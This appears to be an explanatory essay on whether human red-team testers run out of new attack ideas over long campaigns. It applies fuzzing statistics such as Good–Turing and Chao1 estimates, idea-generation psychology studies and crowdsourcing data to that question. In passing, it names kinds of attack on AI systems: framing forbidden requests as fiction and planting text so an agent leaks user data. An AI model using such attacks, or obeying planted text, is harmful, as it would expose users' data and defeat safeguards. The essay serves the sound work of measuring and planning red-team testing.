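# Does human adversarial creativity run out over long testing campaigns?

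## What it means for attackers to run out of new ideas

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy. Security firms adopted the practice for networks and software, and AI companies now apply it to their models. Their testers try to get a chatbot to give forbidden instructions, or plant text that makes an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) leak its user's data. Programs do part of this work, but organisations still pay people to do it too, largely because they expect people to think of attacks that nobody programmed in.

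Attackers' creativity may have a limit. If testers stop producing new kinds of attack after an hour, after the twentieth tester has joined, or after six months, then money spent on further testing pays for repetition. Checking this requires a few definitions. An *attack* is one concrete attempt, such as one prompt, one conversation or one exploit (an input or piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw). A *strategy* is a kind of attack, such as hiding a forbidden request inside a fictional story. A thousand differently worded stories are a thousand attacks that use this one strategy. A *session* is one sitting by one tester, and a *campaign* is all the sessions aimed at a target over days, months or years. *Novelty* is how far an attack differs from everything already in the campaign's record, at a chosen level of detail. The level has to be stated because one analyst may count two stories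 with different characters as the same idea, while another counts them as two. The *sameness threshold* is the rule that settles such cases.

"Running out" can mean that one tester produces fewer new ideas as a session goes on, that each added tester brings fewer, or that the whole campaign produces fewer over time. Any of these can happen without the others. One tester may only be rewording a single trick after ninety minutes while the campaign still turns up new ideas because new people keep joining. Or every tester may feel inventive while all of them work through the same dozen tricks from the same web forum, so the twentieth adds almost nothing. A tired tester needs a break, but a group that all knows the same tricks needs someone with a different background.

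### Four reasons for a falling count

Suppose testers logged ten new strategies in January and one in June. The target may have few flaws left, or the testers may have few ideas left even though plenty of flaws remain. The best testers may have left for a target that pays better. Or the owner may have patched the target, so that ideas that would have worked in January now fail and go unlogged.

Reports to a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid security flaw they report) may thin out after launch because testers spend less time looking, patches block attacks that used to work, few flaws are left to find, or testers run out of ideas. Only the last reason is about human creativity, and the number of reports alone can't distinguish it from the others. Logged hours would show whether effort changed, since finds per hour can hold steady while finds per month collapse. Replaying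 January's attacks on June's system would show what the patches did. It is harder to tell whether testers have run out of ideas or the system has few flaws left. The obvious test is to bring in people who think differently. If they quickly find new kinds of flaw, the earlier testers had missed flaws that were there all along. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence that few flaws remain, because newcomers can share the blind spots of the people they replace.

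Red teams usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It doesn't help much in judging whether attackers have run out of new ideas, because it can rise even after they stop inventing strategies. Suppose testers make 100 attempts in the first week of a campaign, and 20 succeed, using 10 strategies between them. In the tenth week they make 500 attempts and 300 succeed, all using two strategies already on record. The success rate has tripled, though nobody has had a new idea. If the system's owner now blocks those two strategies, the success rate will crash, but the testers may well become more inventive because they can no longer rely on them.

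People who build automated attackers have met the same problem, and they measure variety separately from the number of successes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses three separate measures: the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, the number of threat categories reached out of six, and the distance of each find from known attack patterns. *ASPIRE* (2026), on automated attacks against AI agents, sorts confirmed exploits into categories and computes the Gini–Simpson index, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares, or the chance that two exploits picked at random belong to different categories. For a hundred exploits in four categories, an even split scores 0.75 and a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 scores about 0.06.

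The index works well for detecting when a campaign concentrates on a few easy flaws. It is poor at detecting whether new ideas are still arriving, because rare finds matter most for that, and squaring the shares makes rare categories add almost nothing to the sum.

### The discovery curve

A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct finds against the effort spent. Ecologists have drawn such curves for decades, plotting the number of species found against the number of insects trapped. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, specifically to fuzzing, in which a program (the fuzzer) feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for errors. Each input corresponds to one trapped insect, and its species is whatever property the tester cares about, such as the path the input takes through the code or the error it triggers. Like an insect survey,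 a fuzzing campaign can only sample what is there. In red teaming, each successful attack corresponds to an insect, and the strategy it uses corresponds to the species.

The shape of the curve depends on how evenly probability is spread across the kinds. If kind *i* turns up with probability *pᵢ* at each draw, the chance of having missed it after *n* draws is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected number of kinds found is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all kinds. The table applies this formula to two invented targets, each open to exactly 50 strategies. All 50 are equally likely on the first target, while on the second, five strategies account for 90% of successful attacks and the other 45 share the remaining 10%.

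| Successful attacks so far | Strategies found, all equally likely | Strategies found, 5 common and 45 rare |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 10 |
| 100 | 43 | 14 |
| 200 | 49 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 |

When all strategies are equally likely, the curve rises steeply and then flattens because almost none are left to find. When some are likelier than others, it bends early, once the likeliest have been found, and then rises slowly. After 200 successes on the uneven target, 29 of the 50 strategies are still missing. Yet about 94 of the next 100 attacks would repeat a known strategy if the chance of a repeat stayed the same, so someone reading the reports each week would feel that the attackers had run out of ideas.

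Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who keeps buying packets to complete a set of cards. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) credits Woo and colleagues with treating fuzzing as the weighted version, in which some cards are rarer than others. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, describe the same contrast in biological samples, where a small sample comes close to the true number of species if they are about equally common but falls well short if many are rare.

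Real software looks like the uneven case. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) plotted the number of code branches that 11 fuzzers reached in week-long campaigns on 32 programs. On an ordinary time axis, such curves always seem to level off. When the researchers redrew them on a logarithmic time axis, where each step to the right means ten times as much effort, the levelling-off disappeared for every program but one. For 22 programs the curve was a straight line, which means that each tenfold increase in effort reached about the same number of new branches as the one before. A curve can therefore look flat on an ordinary chart even when there are new branches left to find and they have only become harder to reach.

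### Estimating what nobody has found yet

The curve's present slope is easy to estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. They wanted the probability of an event that had never yet occurred. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find is of an unseen kind is

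*f₁* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of finds so far and *f₁* is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once (the "singletons").

If a kind has appeared once in *n* draws and the draws are interchangeable, its one appearance is equally likely to have fallen on any of them, so the chance that it fell on the last draw is 1/*n*. Summing this over all the singletons gives the chance that the last draw brought something new, which is the slope of the discovery curve at that point. *On species richness and rarefaction* gives the algebra. Strictly, the result describes the draw just made and only estimates the chance for the next one, but the difference is negligible with more than a handful of draws.

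The total number of kinds is harder to pin down. A population could always contain any number of further kinds so rare that no sample of reasonable size would include them. The statistician Anne Chao therefore proposed a lower bound in place of a best guess. Her Chao1 estimate is

*S* + *f₁*² / (2*f₂*),

where *S* is the number of kinds found so far and *f₂* is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly twice. (The full formula multiplies the added term by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which hardly changes it in a large sample.) Schmitz and Rahmann show where it comes from. Suppose that each kind turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, and that the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. Then the ratio of kinds seen once to kinds seen never is λ, and the ratio of kinds seen twice to kinds seen once is λ/2. The second ratio is observable,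 so it yields λ, and λ yields the number never seen. Common kinds drop out of the calculation altogether. They were bound to appear, and, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains, they therefore carry almost no information about what is missing.

In an invented red-team record, 200 successful attacks fall into 40 strategies. Twelve of the strategies appear once and six appear twice. Dividing the 12 strategies seen once by the 200 attacks gives an estimated 6% chance that the next successful attack uses a new strategy. The estimated total is at least 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52 strategies, so at least 12 remain unseen.

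Böhme also adopts a forecasting formula. For this record, it predicts that another 200 successful attacks would produce seven or eight new strategies, compared with 40 from the first 200. After that, the chance that the next successful attack would use a new strategy would be about 2%. Ecologists' rule of thumb is to extrapolate to no more than double the original sample, so this forecast is at that limit.

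These estimates do better than the signal most people rely on, which is how long ago something new last turned up. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path through the code, but the expected wait for the next one, by the Good–Turing estimate, was only about a minute and a half. At 24 hours, AFL had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. One quiet week in a red-team campaign, or one lucky find at the end of it, is similarly weak evidence of how soon attackers will find something new.

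Chao1 is less reliable. Böhme's percentages for the same campaign imply estimated totals of roughly 6,400 paths at 12 hours, 5,200 at 24 hours and 5,408 at the end of the week, when AFL had found 5,392. An estimate designed as a lower bound can therefore be too high on a given day. Small samples add to the uncertainty. In *Spatiotemporal diversity, structure and trophic guilds of insect assemblages*, a survey of 434 insects gave a Chao1 estimate of 128 species, with a 95% interval from 96 to 204. An estimate from a red-team record with a few hundred successes should have an interval about that wide, which is lost if the report gives only "52".

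### How real attackers break the assumptions

Both formulas require independent draws with fixed odds, a target that does not change, and a sameness threshold that stays constant throughout. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes Böhme's framework as general because it isn't tied to a particular programming language, testing objective or way of generating tests. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) has since applied an estimator related to Good–Turing to language models, to predict how many more items of knowledge further queries would reveal. But the evidence that the estimates work in testing comes from fuzzers, which can make a million attempts in a few minutes and don't exchange information. Human attackers learn from what they find, copy one another and face systems that change during the campaign.

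Learning from earlier discoveries changes the chance of making new ones. Some fuzzers learn in a simple way. AFL, for example, keeps every input that reached something new and builds later inputs from it. In the image-library campaign, the curve seemed to be settling at about 3,000 paths just before the sixth hour, but then it jumped, and the final estimate was 5,408. Anyone who had stopped at the plateau would have missed over 40% of what the same fuzzer could find. A human tester who gets past one defence may likewise discover a family of strategies that could not have worked before.

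Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, use the term adaptive bias for the increase in the probability of discovering a specific error during a campaign. This bias may be why the estimates tend to be too low. In the week-long campaigns of Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, every estimator they tried on real programs with an unknown total predicted a maximum that the fuzzer later exceeded. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, propose testing whether adaptive bias explains the low estimates by running the same fuzzers with and without feedback. Böhme expects the bias to fade, since AFL learns only from new finds and these become rarer. That argument is much weaker for people, who also learn from colleagues, conferences and the news.

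In a more extreme case, a testing tool works through a program systematically and never takes the same path twice. Every find then occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find is new stays at 100% until nothing is left to find. Böhme states that his framework does not apply to such tools. An organiser who pays testers only for new strategies gives them an incentive to behave the same way, or at least to leave repeats out of their reports.

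**Copying** has the opposite effect and lowers the estimates. If testers in the 200-attack example see each other's results and copy six of the twelve one-off strategies once each, the record grows to 206 attacks, with six strategies seen once and twelve seen twice. The chance of novelty drops from 6% to about 3%, and the estimated total from 52 to between 41 and 42. The campaign now looks almost finished, even though the strategies nobody has thought of are unchanged.

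Discoveries can also arrive in clumps, as when one tester finds a new approach and logs each variation as a separate strategy. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical program in which one run enters a rarely visited region and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. After 100 runs, the Good–Turing estimate is 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which lowers the estimate to 0.03. The equivalent for red teaming would be to count the sessions that produced at least one strategy no other session found.

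**Patching** changes the population of working attacks while it is being sampled. Suppose that the ten most common strategies in the invented record account for 120 of the 200 attacks, and the owner blocks all ten. Of the 80 successes that would still work, 12 are singletons, so the chance that the next success is new rises to 15%. The testers have the same ideas as before, but they fail more often and a larger share of their remaining successes is new. A sensible analyst would restart the count at each major patch, although this makes each sample smaller.

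The threshold for counting two attacks as the same strategy shifts whenever a new analyst or classifying model takes over the record. Even a consistent judge makes mistakes. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts, asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee, were right only 60% of the time. Errors distort the estimate most when they affect singletons, the strategies seen only once. If the analyst of the 200 attacks mistakes six rewordings of common strategies for new ones, the record will contain 46 strategies, 18 of them singletons, and the estimated total will rise from 52 to 73. Schmitz and Rahmann note that biologists who work with DNA sequences often discard singletons before analysis because so many are reading errors. A red team can't do the same without discarding its evidence of novelty, so it has to check its singletons by hand.

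Even when all the conditions hold, the estimated total applies only to a particular way of searching. Böhme compares a fuzzer's limits to a net that misses everything smaller than its mesh. The 52 in the example is a lower bound on what these testers, with their skills, tools and incentives, would eventually find on this target. It doesn't cover strategies that would never occur to them, so it can't show whether the target is safe or the team's thinking is too narrow. Comparing the finds of two separately recruited groups helps, because a small overlap means that both have missed a lot. Researchers have applied this capture–recapture reasoning to ideas from students.

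A red team can check its estimate without new testers. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose recomputing a fuzzing estimate with the record divided into units of a different length, such as an hour instead of 15 minutes. In theory, the choice of unit should make no real difference to the estimated total. A red team could divide its record by session and then by day, using the version of Chao's formula made for such units. If the two totals differ greatly, it should trust neither.

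## One person over an hour and over months: idea-generation studies

Psychologists have timed people's ideas since the 1950s. They usually ask people to name as many unusual uses as possible for an everyday object, such as a brick or a paperclip, within a time limit. This task is very different from attacking a chatbot, but it lets researchers do what red teams rarely can, which is to keep the target the same, log when each idea arrives, and have strangers rate the ideas without knowing their order.

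### Fewer ideas, and slightly more original ones

These experiments have repeatedly found a *serial order effect*: as a session goes on, people have fewer ideas per minute, but the ideas become more original. Christensen, Guilford and Wilson first demonstrated it in 1957. They gave adults creative tasks lasting 12 to 16 minutes, such as inventing plot titles, and had them draw a line under their latest answer every two minutes. Later answers were more creative. In *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, Beaty and Silvia (2012) criticize the original curves for leaving out anyone with fewer than six, eight or ten answers, depending on the task.

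Beaty and Silvia ran a more precise version. They gave 133 students ten minutes to type creative uses for a brick, and three raters scored every idea from 1 to 5. The students averaged 13.6 ideas each, producing them fastest in the first two minutes and much more slowly after that. The ratings rose sharply with time and flattened towards the end. Most ideas were still ordinary, and each rater gave at least 75% of them a 1 or a 2.

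The traditional explanation, proposed by the psychologist Mednick in 1962, is that memory works like a network in which thinking of one thing activates its neighbours first. "Brick" leads to "wall" long before it leads to anything strange, so people go through the common associations before they reach the rare ones. *To create or to recall?*, a study of one-minute tasks, fits this account. It separates ideas that people remembered from ideas that they made up on the spot. Remembered ideas came faster and made up most of the ideas at the start of each task, while new ones became more frequent later, even though the total rate of ideas was falling.

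Beaty and Silvia argue that people actively direct their search for ideas rather than just waiting for remote associations to surface. They cite experiments by Gilhooly and colleagues in 2007, in which people thought aloud while they worked. About 97% began by recalling uses they already knew. Many never tried anything else, but most eventually switched to a more productive approach, such as mentally taking the object apart and finding uses for the pieces. If ideas improve because people control their thinking in this way, people with more control should need less time to reach good ideas. Beaty and Silvia therefore also gave their students six tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The higher a student's score, the less the ideas improved over time, and the top scorers' first ideas were about as good as their last. The top scorers also took no longer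 than anyone else to type a first idea, so they probably weren't silently discarding the obvious ones. Nobody observed the students' strategies, so this evidence is indirect, and later studies of intelligence and serial order have disagreed.

How large is the effect? Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *"Robust" but Tiny*, reanalysed 4,752 ideas from 202 people, who had two and a half minutes each for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. They scored originality in three ways, and each time later ideas came out as more original, but only just:

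| How originality was scored | Share of variation explained by an idea's position |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | 2.4% |
| Rarity among all participants' ideas | 3.5% |
| Semantic distance | 0.1% |

Each step later in the sequence added about 0.04 points to an idea's human rating, or 1.6% of the average. Of the three measures, rarity is closest to novelty in a red-team record, because it compares each idea with everyone else's. But Barbot and colleagues suspect that it exaggerates the effect, since a few very common ideas tend to come early and heavily influence the calculation. Semantic distance uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measures how different two texts are by the distance between their lists. A red team that tracked novelty only by embedding distance could easily miss an effect this small.

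Barbot and colleagues also checked whether some people consistently improve more than others over a session, and found no reliable pattern. Someone whose ideas improved quickly with the rope might not improve with the paperclip, so a manager could not use one trial session to choose testers for long ones.

Originality rises only a little over a session, which is a poor reason to expect brilliant attacks at the end. But it is evidence that ideas don't get worse, and that matters more for the question of whether people run out.

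### Ideas per minute and originality per idea

A tester can have fewer ideas per minute while each idea becomes more likely to be new. In this invented half-hour session, an idea is "new" if its strategy is not yet in the campaign's record.

| Ten-minute block | Ideas | New ideas | Share that is new | New ideas per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Second | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.4 |
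| Third | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.2 |

The tester has half as many ideas in the second block as in the first and probably feels that ideas are running out, but both blocks yield the same number of new ideas. In the third block, new ideas make up the largest share so far but arrive at half the earlier rate. A manager would have stopped after ten minutes if tracking only the total number of ideas, and would never stop if tracking only the share that were new. Whoever pays for the time needs to know the number of new ideas per minute, which is the slope of the discovery curve.

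The psychological studies mostly report how many ideas people had and how original the average idea was, so they don't show how the rate of highly original ideas changes over time. In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (2015), Lucas and Nordgren asked 24 students for original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. The students averaged 21.8 ideas in the first ten minutes and 15.0 in the next ten. Average originality, on a scale from 1 to 3, rose from 1.76 to 1.88. The share of highly original ideas would have had to rise by about 45% for the second ten minutes to yield as many of them as the first, and the averages don't show whether it did.

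*Time Course of Creativity in Dance*, a study of people composing dances, comes closer to measuring a session's useful output. It found that dancers had more good ideas early in a session, and about two-thirds of these made it into the day's final performance. Later ideas were much rarer but more likely to be kept. The early part of the session still contributed more material overall.

### People expect to run dry sooner than they do

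Before the second ten minutes, Lucas and Nordgren had asked the students how many more ideas they would have. The average guess was 9.8, about a third below the 15.0 they produced. People also guessed too low in an online experiment with four-minute periods. After listing an average of 12.8 uses for a cardboard box, they expected 4.9 more and found 7.9, and the later uses were again slightly more original. In a further experiment, a group that made no prediction did equally well, so making a prediction had not spurred people on.

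Lucas and Nordgren then charged people to continue. Participants earned 2 cents for every way they could think of to raise money for a cancer charity. After four minutes they could pay for four more, or switch to an unrelated task that earned nothing. They learned that earlier participants had made 10 cents on average in the extra time. When the extra time cost 6 cents, 62% declined it, and 30% declined it even at 1 cent. People who declined earned 17 cents in total, those who chose to continue earned 37, and a group that had to continue earned 30. Part of the gap arose because people who declined had only four minutes to earn money instead of eight. People with more ideas left may also have been more willing to pay. Still, many of those who refused to pay 1 cent for an average return of 10 cents probably made a mistake. People were more likely to decline if the first four minutes had felt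 harder, even after accounting for how many ideas they had produced.

Those experiments dealt mainly with how many ideas people expected to produce. Five years later, Lucas and Nordgren (2020), in *The creative cliff illusion*, asked how good people expected their ideas to be. Across eight studies, people predicted that their creativity would decline, but it held steady or improved. Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021) describes several of the studies. In one, 165 people who had worked for charities predicted how creative they would be in each minute of a five-minute task, and then listed ways to increase donations. They expected to get worse, but other people rated their ideas more highly as the task went on. In another, 191 people judged their creativity after finishing and still thought their later ideas were weaker. Lucas and Nordgren argue that ideas become harder to produce,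 and people mistake the difficulty for a drop in quality.

Believing that the best ideas come first may reduce people's creative output. Students and alumni of The Second City, a comedy training school, had up to 15 minutes to write captions for a cartoon, with $150 for the winner. Three professional comedians rated the 91 submissions. The more strongly entrants held this belief, the fewer captions they wrote and the fewer the comedians rated as highly creative. According to Kellogg Insight, however, the researchers measured the belief with a questionnaire, so people who usually run out of jokes early may hold it because it is true of them.

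People with creative experience seem to predict their own output better. In another of the 2020 studies, with 163 people, those who often did creative work predicted that their creativity would stay roughly level, which was still too pessimistic but closer to the truth than the other participants' predictions. The 2015 experiments included 45 performers from a sketch comedy festival, who had seven years' experience on average. They wrote an average of 6.4 endings for a comic scene in four minutes, expected to write 5.3 in the next four, and wrote 6.1, so their guess was only 12% too low. Professional testers may also be better than novices at judging when they have run out of ideas, but a tester's feeling of being stuck is weak evidence that there is nothing left to think of.

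### Repetition over days

Practicing a creative task for weeks is different from persisting at it for minutes. *Practice Does Not Necessarily Make Perfect When It Comes to Creativity* (Kiger, 2020) describes a study in which Melanie Brucks and Szu-chi Huang recruited 413 people online and had them do a few minutes of creative work every morning for 12 days. One group invented product names. The number of unique names they produced barely increased over the 12 days, and judges rated the last day's names as significantly less novel than the first day's. A name such as "Podcast Organizer" can be unique without being novel, just as a new attack can use an old strategy. The other group solved word puzzles with a single answer, such as finding the word that links "shoulder", "sweat" and "sore" (it is "cold"), and got markedly better with practice.

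Brucks thinks practice strengthens the ways of thinking people use most and makes them less likely to try others. That helps with a puzzle that has one answer, but it hurts when the aim is to think differently. In a second study, 507 people invented names over 14 days and said the task was getting easier, even though they were producing fewer good ideas. Within a session, people tend to underrate their later ideas, but over days of practice they can fail to notice that their ideas are getting worse. The evidence over days is mixed, because people were again too pessimistic in a multi-day study from Lucas and Nordgren's 2020 series. Brucks and Huang's result shows that repetition can make ideas less novel, but not that it always does.

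### What success did to contributors at Dell

The best-known evidence over months comes from IdeaStorm, a website that the computer maker Dell opened in 2007 for anyone to suggest products and improvements. Thousands of suggestions arrived in the first few months, then activity fell steeply and levelled off at a modest rate. Barry Bayus, a marketing professor, analysed two years of the site's public data in *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas over Time*. According to *Crowdsourcing* (2012), a blog summary of the work, almost 85% of participants posted only one idea, and only about 5% posted an idea that Dell carried out.

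People who posted repeatedly were more likely than one-time contributors to have an idea that Dell used. But once Dell had used one, they were unlikely to succeed again. Their next suggestions resembled those Dell had already adopted, so they were less diverse. According to *Crowdsourcing*, an article from Bayus's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, his interpretation is that people narrowed their thinking to what they believed Dell wanted. The effect was weaker among those who commented on a wide range of other people's ideas.

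Success is rare enough that few contributors would repeat it even if their creativity didn't decline, so the lack of a second success would be weak evidence on its own. But Bayus adjusted for differences in creativity and skill between contributors, and the return to similar ideas is harder to explain by chance. Audia and Goncalo (2007), in *Past Success and Creativity over Time*, had predicted the same pattern for inventors of hard disk drives. They expected successful inventors to produce more new ideas but less divergent ones, because successful people exploit what they already know.

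The site's total output may have fallen for a different reason. *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas Under Consumer Learning* applies an economic model to IdeaStorm data. In the model, contributors at first overestimate the potential of their ideas and underestimate what these would cost Dell, so the site fills up with suggestions that have little chance. As people learn, they can stop posting weak ideas without becoming less inventive. That would explain fewer posts, but not why successful contributors returned to similar ideas.

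Newer research suggests that the size of the success matters. Dirk Deichmann and three co-researchers (2025) studied 1,145 ideas that 236 employees had submitted to their company's internal platform over four years. Ordinary successes made no significant difference to an employee's next idea, but after an unusually large reward, the next idea was about 42% less likely to be implemented. The employees who won these rewards also collaborated less, which accounts for some of the drop. In *Ideators' success in innovation tournaments*, Pescher, Tellis and Füller (2025) studied nine contests for large corporations and stressed diversity of skills as a reason people take part repeatedly, so repeated participation isn't necessarily a sign of fixation.

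A successful attack is similar to an idea that Dell adopts, because the tester learns what works and has good reason to try something close to it, especially if the organiser pays for each success. A red team that wants variety should therefore compare what its testers try after their first big success with their own earlier attempts and with the rest of the record.

### From bricks to attacks

The idea-generation tasks in Lucas and Nordgren's 2015 studies took between 4 and 20 minutes, and Lucas and Nordgren called for research on longer projects. A red-team session can last hours, much longer than these experiments measured, so it would be a guess to say that the rise continues into a third hour. There are hints that it might not. Beaty and Silvia's ratings flattened by the tenth minute, and Barbot and colleagues found that human ratings rose more and more slowly and began to fall at the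 very end of the sequence.

Unlike a brick, a chatbot responds to each attempt by refusing, complying or partly complying, and the tester can use every response. This feedback could help testers keep producing ideas for much longer than a brick does, because each partial success suggests a next step. It could also keep them on one line of attack, as Dell's approval seems to have done to its contributors. The brick experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

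Judges in these studies rate how creative an idea seems, but an attack has to work. A few of the 2015 tasks had answers that were simply right or wrong. In one, people made words from seven letters. They found 29.7 in the first four minutes and 15.0 in the next four, when they had expected only 8.0. The letters allow a limited number of words, so some of the fall may reflect a shrinking supply of answers. The drop was much smaller with word-link puzzles, where plenty of unsolved ones remained: people solved 9.8 and then 8.7. Brucks and Huang's puzzle solvers improved from day to day, while the people inventing names came up with less novel ones. If red teaming involves both solving problems and inventing ideas, testers would become better at making familiar strategies work while thinking of fewer unfamiliar ones, and their attack success rate would rise as novelty fell.

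The order of attacks in a red-team log can also mislead. *Innovative ideas desire earlier communication* (2023) describes a reverse serial order effect in group problem-solving. Barbot and colleagues explain that when people think alone before sharing their ideas with a group, the quality of the shared ideas peaks early and then declines, probably because people share their best ideas first to make an impression. Testers who prepare at home may do the same. Their first logged attack could be the product of a week's thought, and the drop in novelty after it would be weak evidence of how their creativity changes during a session.

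None of these studies measured how the novelty of red teamers' ideas changed from hour to hour or with tiredness. The nearest evidence comes from students and online volunteers. *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load* found weak signs that ideas got worse towards the end of a task when people carried an extra mental workload, but a few minutes of extra workload is not the same as a long day. In Brucks and Huang's second study, repeated practice did more harm later in the day, and people who worked at 11 p.m. had the worst productivity over time, though time of day is only a rough measure of tiredness.

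A red team could get better evidence from its own sessions by time-stamping every attempt, including failures, and counting the strategies that first appear in the record each hour. If the count falls in the third hour, the tester could be tired or could have run out of ideas for that target. To find out which, the organiser could then move some testers to an unfamiliar target and compare them with rested testers starting on the same target. If the moved testers find new strategies as fast as the rested ones, tiredness probably did not cause the slowdown.

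## Many people working separately: five collections of student ideas

When one tester slows down, an organiser can add another, but how much the newcomer contributes depends on how often their ideas repeat someone else's. That is hard to measure in a red team whose members swap tricks, but easier in a classroom. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) analysed 1,368 ideas from 279 students in five university classes on innovation and product development. Students typically submitted five ideas each, without seeing anyone else's. One class looked for new ventures, one for web-based products and one for classroom technologies. The other two, a year apart, looked for physical products under $50 for college students. A typical entry described an idea in a few sentences, such as a service that seats single people together on flights.

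### Deciding which ideas are the same

A class that submits 290 ideas has 41,905 pairs of ideas that might match. Kornish and Ulrich calculated that having three people judge every pair in all five collections would take 2,500 hours. Instead, they gave each of 230 student raters a list of about 80 ideas. The raters grouped the similar ones and then picked out any that were "identical or essentially identical". The lists overlapped, so about four raters saw each pair on average.

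The strict rule counted two ideas as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw the pair called them identical. A looser rule required only 50%. For a pair that four raters saw, the strict rule required three votes and the looser one required two.

Under the looser rule, a series of matching pairs connected a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve, which are obviously different products. Kornish and Ulrich therefore merged a group of ideas only if every idea in it matched every other. A red team will undercount its strategies if its software merges attacks linked only through a series of similar pairs.

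### From repeats to a total

They estimated the total using capture–recapture, a method from wildlife ecology. If someone catches fish, throws them back and keeps catching the same ones, the lake probably holds few fish. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a related use, in which statisticians treated Shakespeare's works as a sample and estimated how many words he knew but never used.

Suppose that there are *T* possible ideas, each equally likely to come up. As with the discovery curve, the chance that *n* draws all miss a particular idea is then (1 − 1/*T*)ⁿ. For large *T* this is very close to *e*^(−*n*/*T*). That is also the expected share of ideas that nobody has had yet and, because all ideas are equally likely, the chance that the next one is new:

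*p*(*n*) = *e*^(−*an*), where *a* = 1/*T*.

Adding up these chances from the first idea to the *n*th gives the expected number of unique ideas. If an integral replaces the sum, the result is

*u* = *T*(1 − *e*^(−*n*/*T*)).

As *n* grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and *u* approaches *T*.

The first of the two physical-product classes submitted 290 ideas, of which 271 were unique under the strict rule. The formula gives 271 when *T* is about 2,115, a value a computer can find by trial and error. As a check, 290/2,115 is 0.137, *e*^(−0.137) is 0.872, and 2,115 × (1 − 0.872) is about 271.

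A rougher calculation shows where this number comes from. If each of the 41,905 pairs has a 1-in-*T* chance of matching, 19 repeats suggest that *T* is about 41,905/19, or roughly 2,200. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 19 repeats, and its 95% interval runs from 1,333 to 3,333.

Under the looser rule, 252 of the 290 ideas were unique. Kornish and Ulrich report that count but give totals only for the strict rule. Solving the same equation with 252 gives a total of about 1,000, less than half the strict-rule total. The table shows projections from both totals of what would happen if similar students kept submitting ideas.

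| Ideas collected | Unique ideas, strict rule | Chance the next is new | Unique ideas, looser rule | Chance the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 271 | 87% | 252 | 75% |
| 1,000 | about 800 | 62% | about 630 | 37% |
| 3,000 | about 1,600 | 24% | about 960 | 5% |

At five ideas each, 600 students would produce 3,000. Under the strict rule, the next student would still add roughly one new idea. Under the looser rule, it would take about four more students to get one, and the organiser might reasonably stop. The two cases differ only in how many raters have to agree on a match. Both projections go well beyond double the original sample, the limit ecologists usually observe, so the last row is only an illustration.

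A class runs out of new ideas much sooner when sameness is defined more broadly. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas by shared need, such as carrying particular items on a trip, and by general category, such as travel. The 290 ideas covered 147 of an estimated 225 needs and 88 of an estimated 103 categories. By these estimates, the class had found 85% of the categories but only 13% of the individual ideas.

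The next year, a class of 58 new students worked from the same brief and came up with many of the same themes. Both collections had clusters about dirty dishes, alarm clocks and dorm-room storage, and in both about 5% of the ideas were about bathrooms. The second had almost nothing about cycling, a common theme in the first. If new testers on a red team resemble the old ones this closely, they may add many new attacks but hardly any new categories.

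### Narrow topics, and ideas too rare to show up

The last column of this table applies the same equation to the unique counts under the looser rule. The other figures are from Kornish and Ulrich and use the strict rule.

| Topic | Ideas | Unique | Estimated total | 95% interval | Estimated total, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 1,205–3,704 | about 580 |
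| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 1,493–4,762 | about 850 |
| Physical products, 2008 | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 1,333–3,333 | about 1,010 |
| Physical products, 2009 | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 1,299–3,226 | about 640 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 806–1,493 | about 400 |

The totals for the four broader topics don't differ significantly from one another, but all are significantly higher than the total for classroom technologies. The classroom brief specified both the kind of solution and where people would use it, which left less room for variety. Likewise, a red team whose only task is to make an email agent leak one file should expect repeats sooner than a team that can attack the agent however it likes.

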